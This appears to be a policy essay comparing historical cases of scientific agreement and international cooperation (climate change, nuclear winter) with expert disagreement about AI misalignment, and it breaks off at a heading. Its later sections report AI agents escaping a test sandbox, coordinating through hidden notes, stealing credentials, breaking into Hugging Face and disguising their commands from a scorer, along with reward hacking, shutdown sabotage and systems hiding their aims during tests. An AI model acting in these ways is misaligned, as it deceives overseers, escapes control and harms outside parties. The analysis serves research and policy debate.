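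Emissions kept rising for most of this period. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts carbon dioxide from fossil fuels at about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 and a projected 38.2 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 0.4 per cent lower than the year before, partly because the war with Iran reduced oil use. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes. According to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the UN calculates that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 18 per cent by 2030 to return warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. They would fall by at most 8 per cent if countries carried out all their plans.

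Climate change is therefore strong evidence that scientific agreement is not enough to bring about limits. It may be enough for less demanding cooperation, since governments meet every year and report their emissions under common rules. It may also have helped to slow the growth of emissions, which fell from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent in the latest, though cheaper solar and wind power would probably have slowed it anyway. A defender of the sufficiency claim could answer that scientists agree on the cause but have never identified the point where warming becomes catastrophic. That reply is consistent with the threshold experiments, but it sets a much stricter condition, which scientists may never meet for most dangers.

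### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a study in *Science* of how a nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would send smoke high into the atmosphere, where it would absorb sunlight, warming the air around it and cooling the ground below. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would produce 225 million tons of smoke. Sunlight at the northern middle latitudes would fall by more than 95 per cent for over a week, and temperatures would stay below freezing for about three months. A war of only 100 megatons could also have large effects if it struck cities, although they used different assumptions about smoke for that scenario.

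American weapons scientists had already reached a similar result. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal Lawrence Livermore laboratory study from August 1983, which found that continental interiors could cool by up to 30°C. The scientists warned that some of their assumptions were plainly invalid, including that smoke would leave the air as it does in normal weather.

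Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computer centre, modelled the problem the same year. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) credits Stenchikov with extending the American work to three dimensions and including the heat that oceans store. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) gives a much less favourable account. Its analysts thought Soviet researchers probably took their basic data from a meeting in Boston in April 1983. The researchers ran a simplified version of an American climate model that Aleksandrov had obtained on earlier visits, and presented their results in August. One run took 40 hours on their computer, compared with about eight minutes on an American Cray-1. The CIA reported that Soviet scientists privately acknowledged errors that made their results more severe, but publicly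 maintained that the danger was certain.

The CIA had some motive to belittle Soviet work, and at least one Soviet scientist, Georgy Golitsyn, worked separately, adapting a model of dust storms on Mars. But if Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were using American data and an American model, their agreement with the Americans added little evidence, because any error in them would affect both results. The two groups publicly supported the same conclusion without having tested it independently.

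The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment then organized a broader international assessment, with about 300 scientists from some 30 countries, including both superpowers. They concluded in 1985 that failed harvests after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions.

Researchers then revised the estimates several times. In 1986 the American modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who allowed for the oceans and for rain washing out smoke, found a much milder effect that some people called "nuclear autumn". The TTAPS team had first expected land to cool by 28 to 38 degrees, from an average of 13°C to between −15 and −25°C. In 1990 it expected average cooling of 10 to 20 degrees beneath the smoke. Since 2007 Alan Robock, Stenchikov and colleagues have again found severe cooling, which lasts about a decade in their models. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons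 laboratory dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to have such effects. Scientists have thus agreed since the 1980s that the danger is possible but still disagree about its size.

### Did nuclear winter change arsenals?

An award notice from KAUST, the Saudi university where Stenchikov works, credits the agreement between American and Soviet scientists with helping to persuade Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody could win a nuclear war. A notice from a scientist's employer is weak evidence, but both leaders did take an interest. Retro Report, an American documentary producer, has footage of Reagan citing "a great many reputable scientists" on the subject in February 1985. Gorbachev went further in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), recalling that the Russian and American models had been a great stimulus to act. He was speaking about fifteen years after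 the events, when he was campaigning on the environment and had reason to stress an environmental motive.

The CIA predicted in December 1984 that Moscow would not change its weapons policies solely because of nuclear winter research, since the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no American response to it. Gorbachev took power three months later, so the prediction concerned his predecessors. Sovietologist (2008), a blog on Soviet history, reports no evidence that the idea ever influenced Soviet or Russian nuclear strategy. The historian Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that his colleagues have been too dismissive, because the theory influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in both countries. His case is stronger for an influence on public debate than on policy.

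The scientists had access to Gorbachev. Yevgeny Velikhov, who promoted the Soviet research on nuclear winter, became one of his close advisers. But according to von Hippel's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, the exchanges between Velikhov's committee and American scientists dealt with the ABM Treaty and arms control more broadly, neither of which depends on how smoke affects the climate.

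The treaties are better evidence of the theory's influence than anyone's recollections. In 1987 the superpowers banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which were a small part of their arsenals. A 1991 treaty let each side keep 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Carl Sagan, one of the TTAPS team, had suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to trigger a nuclear winter. Governments trying to avoid that outcome would have aimed for numbers near his range, but the 1991 limit was far above it. The theory may have made Gorbachev more willing to negotiate, but it does not seem to have determined the terms.

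One reason may be that scientists could agree about the smoke without agreeing on arms reductions, since a government could respond to the theory without any treaty. If a large attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests, each side has reason to avoid burning cities, whatever the other side does. The CIA thought that Soviet planners who took the theory seriously might choose smaller and more accurate warheads, targets that burn less easily, or a more extensive missile defence.

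### Cost, unequal losses and mistrust

Governments that accepted the science of climate change still faced the cost of acting on it. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm worldwide, $10 of it to one country. That country will pay up to $10 to avoid emitting the tonne, although the world would gain from paying up to $100. It also gains $10 from every tonne that another country avoids, even if it cuts nothing itself, so it has reason to leave the effort to others. Rising emissions elsewhere also weaken the incentive to cut. Europa Press' *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026) reports projected falls of 0.9 per cent in China and 1.3 per cent in the United States, and a projected rise of 4.4 per cent in India. Given each country's share of emissions, India's increase would cancel about three-quarters of the combined Chinese and American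 fall.

Protecting the ozone layer cost little enough for the United States to gain even by acting alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring benefits of $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at $1.4 trillion if no other country joined in. CFC makers could also sell substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy, means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and factories.

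Substitutes are now changing this comparison. CSIRO reports that solar and wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions from rising energy demand. According to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*, China's emissions have not grown since March 2024, and its solar output rose 43 per cent in 2025. The scientific finding was firm long before then, so cheap equipment probably explains the change better than scientific agreement does.

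Losses are unequal too. *IPCC* (Bomzan, 2022) describes long disputes between richer and poorer governments over "losses and damages" in that year's summary, a phrase that bears on who should pay for past harm. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also setting limits for developing countries. The CIA noted that the Soviet Union might suffer more from a nuclear winter, because winds could carry smoke there from the United States and Europe before Soviet smoke reached the United States.

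Domestic opponents had an easier task where the science was still uncertain. American oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that disputed climate research in the 1990s. Edward Teller, who was promoting Reagan's missile defence programme, looked for ways to refute the TTAPS study, though he conceded that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, finds that political interests seem to have influenced both the models' assumptions and the criticisms of the models. The CIA expected Soviet officials to behave similarly, demanding exceptionally strong proof of any theory that contradicted their military doctrine.

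Mistrust affected even the scientific exchanges. American officials worried that Aleksandrov's visits gave Moscow access to advanced computers, and 1619 Education reports that the Reagan administration sought new restrictions on such access in 1986. Aleksandrov had disappeared in Madrid the year before. In August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States over an unrelated matter, the Speaker of the House's visit to Taiwan.

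### Where the cases fall

In the table below, scientists count as agreeing if, when governments made their decision, most specialists on both sides accepted that the danger was real and roughly how large it was. Cooperation means that rivals accepted limits on their own conduct. The table leaves out Bretton Woods, because Britain and the United States were allies, and the commodity talks, because experts agreed that cooperation would bring no gain.

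On this strict standard, four cases contradict the claim that agreement is necessary, and climate change contradicts the claim that it is sufficient. If agreeing that the danger exists counts as agreement, those four cases no longer contradict the first claim, but nuclear winter becomes a second case against the claim that agreement is sufficient, so that claim fails on either standard. The ABM Treaty is the most doubtful case because there is little evidence on Soviet experts.

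| | Rivals accepted limits | Rivals did not accept limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists agreed** | ABM Treaty, 1972 (doubtful); Mediterranean rules on pollution from land, 1980 | Climate change (United States and China) |
| **Scientists did not agree** | Nuclear test moratorium, 1958; Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963; sulphur cuts, 1985 (without the United States); Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ban on underground tests, 1963 (the dispute was over detection); nuclear winter, 1980s; deforestation and coral reefs (not mainly between rivals) |

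## Expert disagreement about misalignment and whether it blocks cooperation

Scientists do not agree on the danger of misalignment, by the standard applied to those historical cases. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for all humanity range from about zero (Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer) to 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both figures and asked 111 specialists why such estimates differ. Two much larger surveys show what most researchers think.

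### What researchers answer when asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. One question asked for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

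In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3 per cent named an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

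These results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still worry most about something that is happening now. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in a similar order, with 83 per cent calling the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern and 46 per cent saying the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The probability estimates matter more than the ranking for the precondition claim, since governments can cooperate against a danger that is not their greatest worry. But a minister who asks researchers an open question about AI will probably hear about deepfakes first.

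### How the method changes the numbers

Most researchers invited to these surveys did not respond. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the 2023 AI Impacts survey, objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as the whole group. The match is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers already worried about AI risk, but weaker evidence about researchers who ignored every email. The latest survey had a lower response rate than the 2023 one, 10 per cent compared with 15. AI Impacts puts the rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4 per cent, though it is assessing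 a rival's work.

Wording can change the answer even more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Respondents saw a 50% chance by 2042 for the first question and by 2098 for the second. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same situation, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

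Expert surveys use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 36 per cent of the language technology specialists surveyed agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In that study, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without any misalignment.

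The estimates depend most on which experts are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who answered almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment as AI Impacts' respondents had in 2023. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60 per cent range, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. Most people who attend an evening on AI risk already take it seriously. The estimates that company insiders gave in 2026 have a similar selection problem. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, the non-profit group Palisade Research interviewed Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade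 concedes that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. By contrast, AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few employees of frontier developers, because those companies publish less than they used to.

### What separates the worried from the unworried

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Only 9 per cent, at most about ten people, were safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

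| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
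| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to trust that it could be switched off, think the risks were overstated and want AGI sooner. Those who expected AI to act as an agent tended to disagree on all three points.

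Field also found that many respondents did not know ideas that safety researchers rely on. Only 21 per cent knew well or fairly well the idea of instrumental convergence, the tendency of a capable system to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal is. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the idea of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the rest to think people could always turn an AI off (15 per cent compared with 41 per cent).

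Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The study's only causal test was an experiment that randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read. Their opinions barely changed, whether the text was a warning about superintelligence or an ordinary magazine article. Reading a few pages is a weak test of persuasion, but the result gives little reason to expect that scientists will converge once they have read the same papers.

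### Four questions in dispute

*How soon will very capable systems arrive?* In 2016 the median respondent to AI Impacts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2024 the median respondent expected this by 2042. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, in which 22 per cent said that it did and 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether AI that does AI research would improve itself faster and faster. Of the four disputes, this is the one that events are most likely to settle.

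In Field's survey, half of all respondents expected advanced AIs to develop unintended drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to expect this than academics and industry staff.

Experts also disagree about whether developers would notice and correct misalignment. The groups differ far more on the off switch than on aims, and safety researchers hardly trust it. Much of the disagreement about misalignment may therefore be about correction rather than aims, although the safety researchers' average is uncertain because so few of them answered. Experts can also read the same event in opposite ways. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The researchers running the test did not know about the attack, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg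 article. A worried expert sees a failure of oversight, while a sceptic can answer that investigators later reconstructed what happened, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, which is a bad way of pursuing a goal that people had set.

Experts disagree about what counts as evidence. Those who want a demonstration are close to what the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, calls the engineering approach, which means looking at the faults of past and present systems and working out which will get worse. Those who accept theoretical arguments take what he calls the philosophical approach. Both groups count an incident like the one in July as evidence, but several of Field's respondents dismissed extrapolation from trends altogether.

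### The worried case and the sceptical case in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he added that the risk from present models is low. His warning is therefore about systems not yet built. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

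Such warnings start with the way companies use AI agents, which are being given longer tasks and less supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate contracts and make sales calls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects the reasons why more capable agents might go wrong. Greater intelligence does not bring better aims, and training can give a system aims that its developers did not intend. Almost any aim gives the system a reason to protect itself and gather resources. If it gains control of critical systems, nobody gets a second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, add that engineers cannot inspect these systems' plans. The argument does not require a hostile machine or a particular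 date, but it is weakest when it is used to estimate a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, called 10 per cent within a decade a reasonable estimate, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

A good sceptical case in 2026 has to accept that AI has become very capable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) grants that some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make further changes easier, but denies that such results alone demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A sceptic can also question the final step of the argument, to human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation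 would not entail extinction, because people live in many places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, so an AI would need some further means of killing the survivors.

The sceptic can then ask for evidence at every step. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. A worried researcher would reply that there are many routes to disaster, and that whatever makes one step likely tends to make the next one likely too. The point about survivors matters least for cooperation, because a system that nobody could stop would endanger both the United States and China even if it left most people alive.

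### The blocking argument

Someone who thinks that this disagreement prevents cooperation could argue as follows.

1. Governments cooperate only against dangers they believe in.
2. They take their beliefs about technical dangers from experts.
3. Experts disagree about misalignment.

Therefore governments will not cooperate against misalignment.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a government cannot form a belief when its advisers disagree. But a minister whose three advisers put the chance of disaster at 2, 10 and 30 per cent might well use the 10 per cent estimate. Each of the stated premises is also open to objection.

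### States prepare for disasters they think unlikely

A government can take precautions against a disaster without thinking that it will happen. The Netherlands designed the sea defences of its most populous provinces for a storm expected about once in 10,000 years. In the earlier example of two rival states, a limit that reduces each state's payoff by 6 points is worth accepting to avoid a loss of 100 only if the chance of disaster is above 6 per cent. The median researcher's estimate was below 6 per cent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and above it in the next one. If the limit reduced each payoff by only half a point, a chance above half a per cent would justify it, and experts who put the danger at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent would both recommend it. Expert disagreement therefore obstructs a precaution only when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of its break-even point, which is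 much more likely when the precaution requires a large sacrifice.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They ask what a benevolent planner acting for all humankind would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all. But if the model sets no upper limit on how much people can gain from greater wealth, the benefits of AI could outweigh the risk of extinction.

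But the planner has no rival, whereas a state has reason to leave restraint to others. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world now spends far too little on AI safety, so real governments are not behaving like their planner. The objection refutes the premise that governments must believe a disaster is likely before they act, but it does not show that they will pay for expensive precautions.

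### Leaders choose which experts to believe

Leaders often listen to the advisers whose advice suits them, as one of the schools of thought that Haas described would predict. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that politicians should be clear about AI if the people who develop it are clear. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that she also invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace of development. She did not wait for AI researchers in general to agree. The Union has few frontier developers of its own, so she may have found the worried experts easier to believe than an American or Chinese leader would.

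Voters can also influence governments directly, as they did over fallout. Dima describes a poll for Politico of adults in six Western countries. The share who wanted to pause AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and in each country more than half saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

This freedom to choose can also work against cooperation. A leader who wants to win the race can cite the 3 per cent of researchers who name existential risk as their main worry, while an opponent can cite the median estimate of 10 per cent. Both figures come from surveys. Disagreement among experts gives a reluctant government an excuse, but the government would still be reluctant if the experts agreed.

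### Experts who differ on the odds can want the same precautions

The surveys suggest that AI experts broadly support modest precautions, whatever odds they give of catastrophe. In Field's survey, 43 per cent thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks, yet 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 72 per cent wanted more or much more safety research.

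An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, suggests that some of this agreement crosses company lines. According to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, more than 1,250 researchers and executives signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned that society may need the "option to buy time", and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to deliberately slow the most advanced work. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely can support this, because developing those tools requires far less sacrifice than using them. The signatories chose themselves, so their number does not show how many of their colleagues agree.

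Researchers do not agree, however, on how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace would make its respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Of those who answered, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. Experts therefore disagree about limits on development but mostly agree about preparing for them. Two rival governments could work out how to measure the most advanced systems, and how each would check that the other had stopped, while their scientists still disagreed about whether anyone should stop.

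## Reaching agreement on a danger that may give no warning

Scientists may not agree about misalignment even with better measurements, because a misaligned system might behave like a safe one in every test. With ozone loss and fallout, researchers had advance signs, meaning evidence of the danger that they could measure before a catastrophe. Chlorine destroys ozone in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a capable AI system might behave well only while people are testing it.

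### Why a dangerous system can look like a safe one

Developers can score a system's behavior in training, but not its aims. Suppose two systems, X and Y, respond to every training task as their developers hoped, and so get identical scores. X has learned to do what its users intend. Y has learned to pursue something else, such as the highest possible score, but during training the best way to get it is to do what users intend. Y has another reason to behave well if it can foresee that developers will correct a system that misbehaves.

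Their behaviour differs only when Y could achieve more by disobeying, for instance when it has access to outside networks, little supervision and some way to resist correction. Developers cannot fully recreate those conditions in a test, because giving Y a real chance to escape would create the danger they were testing for. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

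The argument assumes that Y is very capable, with a stable aim and the ability to foresee correction and judge accurately when disobedience would succeed. A weaker system with the same aim would probably misjudge its chances, and its developers would catch it. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may see many clumsy failures before they face a system that can hide its aims. They may get no such warning if capabilities jump, or if they train away each failure without removing the aim that caused it. Scientists can therefore disagree about whether a warning will come, as well as about the danger itself.

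### How the same evidence moves two scientists

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Let *D* mean that a system is dangerous, *S* that it is safe, and *E* a piece of evidence:

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*E* | *S*) × P(*S*)]

Suppose a worried scientist puts the chance that a new system is dangerous at 50 per cent, and a doubtful colleague puts it at 1 per cent. They agree that a safe system would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean test record, and a dangerous one an 80 per cent chance. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such systems, the worried scientist expects 500 to be dangerous. Of these, 400 would have a clean record, as would 475 of the 500 safe ones. After a clean record, her estimate is therefore 400 out of 875, or 46 per cent. Her colleague expects 10 dangerous systems, of which 8 would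 have a clean record, along with about 940 of the 990 safe ones. His estimate falls to 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose instead that the system breaks out of a test, and that both scientists think a dangerous system would do this with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.1. The table shows the result, and what happens if they also disagree about those probabilities. Every row starts from their original estimates.

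| Evidence | Worried scientist (starts at 50%) | Doubtful scientist (starts at 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test record | 46% | 0.8% |
| Incident, with agreed probabilities | 86% | 6% |
| Incident, but he thinks a safe system would cause one with probability 0.5 | 86% | 1.2% |
| Incident, but he gives it a probability of 0.1 for a dangerous system and 0.3 for a safe one | 86% | 0.3% |

Clean tests hardly bring the two scientists' estimates closer together. More tests would help only if each gave independent evidence. Twenty independent clean results would lower the worried scientist's estimate to about 3 per cent, but a system that hides its aims in one test would probably hide them in the other nineteen.

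An incident raises both estimates but still leaves the scientists 80 points apart. As long as they agree on how likely an incident is if the system is dangerous and if it is safe, her odds that it is dangerous remain 99 times his. Three independent incidents would bring them to 99.5 and 69 per cent. Governments may need fewer incidents to justify a limit. In the earlier example, where a limit sacrifices 6 points to prevent a loss of 100, one incident brings the doubtful scientist almost to the 6 per cent at which the limit is worthwhile, and a second would bring him to 27 per cent.

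The last two rows of the table are more discouraging. If the doubtful scientist thinks the test would have provoked the same behavior from a safe system half the time, the incident barely changes his estimate of the danger. In the last row, he thinks a dangerous system would have avoided such an obvious blunder, so the incident reassures him and alarms his colleague, even though both have used Bayes' rule correctly.

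### Demonstrations, simulations and shared tests

Researchers could settle some of these disputes about probabilities by experiment. They could train a hidden aim into a model, give the model to colleagues who do not know the aim, and count how often their tests find it. This would give them an estimate of how often dangerous systems pass, to replace the invented 0.8. However, an aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

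Other laboratory demonstrations use ordinary models in contrived situations. Models have cheated at chess without being told to, and one sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a small share of runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. These results should carry weight with a sceptic who wanted proof that such behaviour is possible. They are a poor guide to how common it is, because the experimenters were searching for situations that would produce it.

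Simulation lets developers rerun an event in a setting where the system can do no harm. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This is encouraging for those products, but it suggests that behaviour depends heavily on the setting, so a good result in one may not hold in another. Scientists also cannot simulate a system that does not yet exist, because they have no equations that predict what aims it would learn.

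Shared evaluations would at least give scientists in rival countries the same results to argue about. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that this Chinese AI safety organisation launched in 2025 because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and are not independently verified. The platform applies one method to models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's findings for early 2026 showed improved safeguards against misuse but stagnating safety against loss of control. In August, Concordia AI reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

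Chinese state bodies have started to test for similar things. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. Scientists from both countries also sit on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published by Singapore's AI safety institute. It sets out principles for validating systems before deployment, monitoring them in operation and being able to interrupt them.

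These projects are better at measuring what a system can do than what it would do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of the skills a model would need to copy itself. The institute warns that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to without prompting. Capability scores can still help two governments agree on when to take more care, since a system without the skills to escape is less dangerous whatever its aims. But two countries that rely on the same test will miss the same dangers, much as Soviet and American researchers on nuclear winter shared a climate model and its errors.

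### What OpenAI and METR found at Hugging Face

The July intrusion began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

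In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI blamed a rare combination of circumstances. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents rarely gave up, and they turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked. They also discovered they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in these notes.

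From 8 July, agents used flaws in the package store to reach the internet, where they collected login details that people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator control of one cluster of its machines. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion but did not understand them in time. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package store. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the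 company missed and did not act on.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward for it, which made similar cheating more likely. Attempts to probe forbidden systems became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident.

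METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But the agents assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so those that attacked Hugging Face were mostly looking for clues about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so submitting a calculated flag would have succeeded.

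In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, but they altered records that people might also read.

### Misalignment, poor containment or a faulty test

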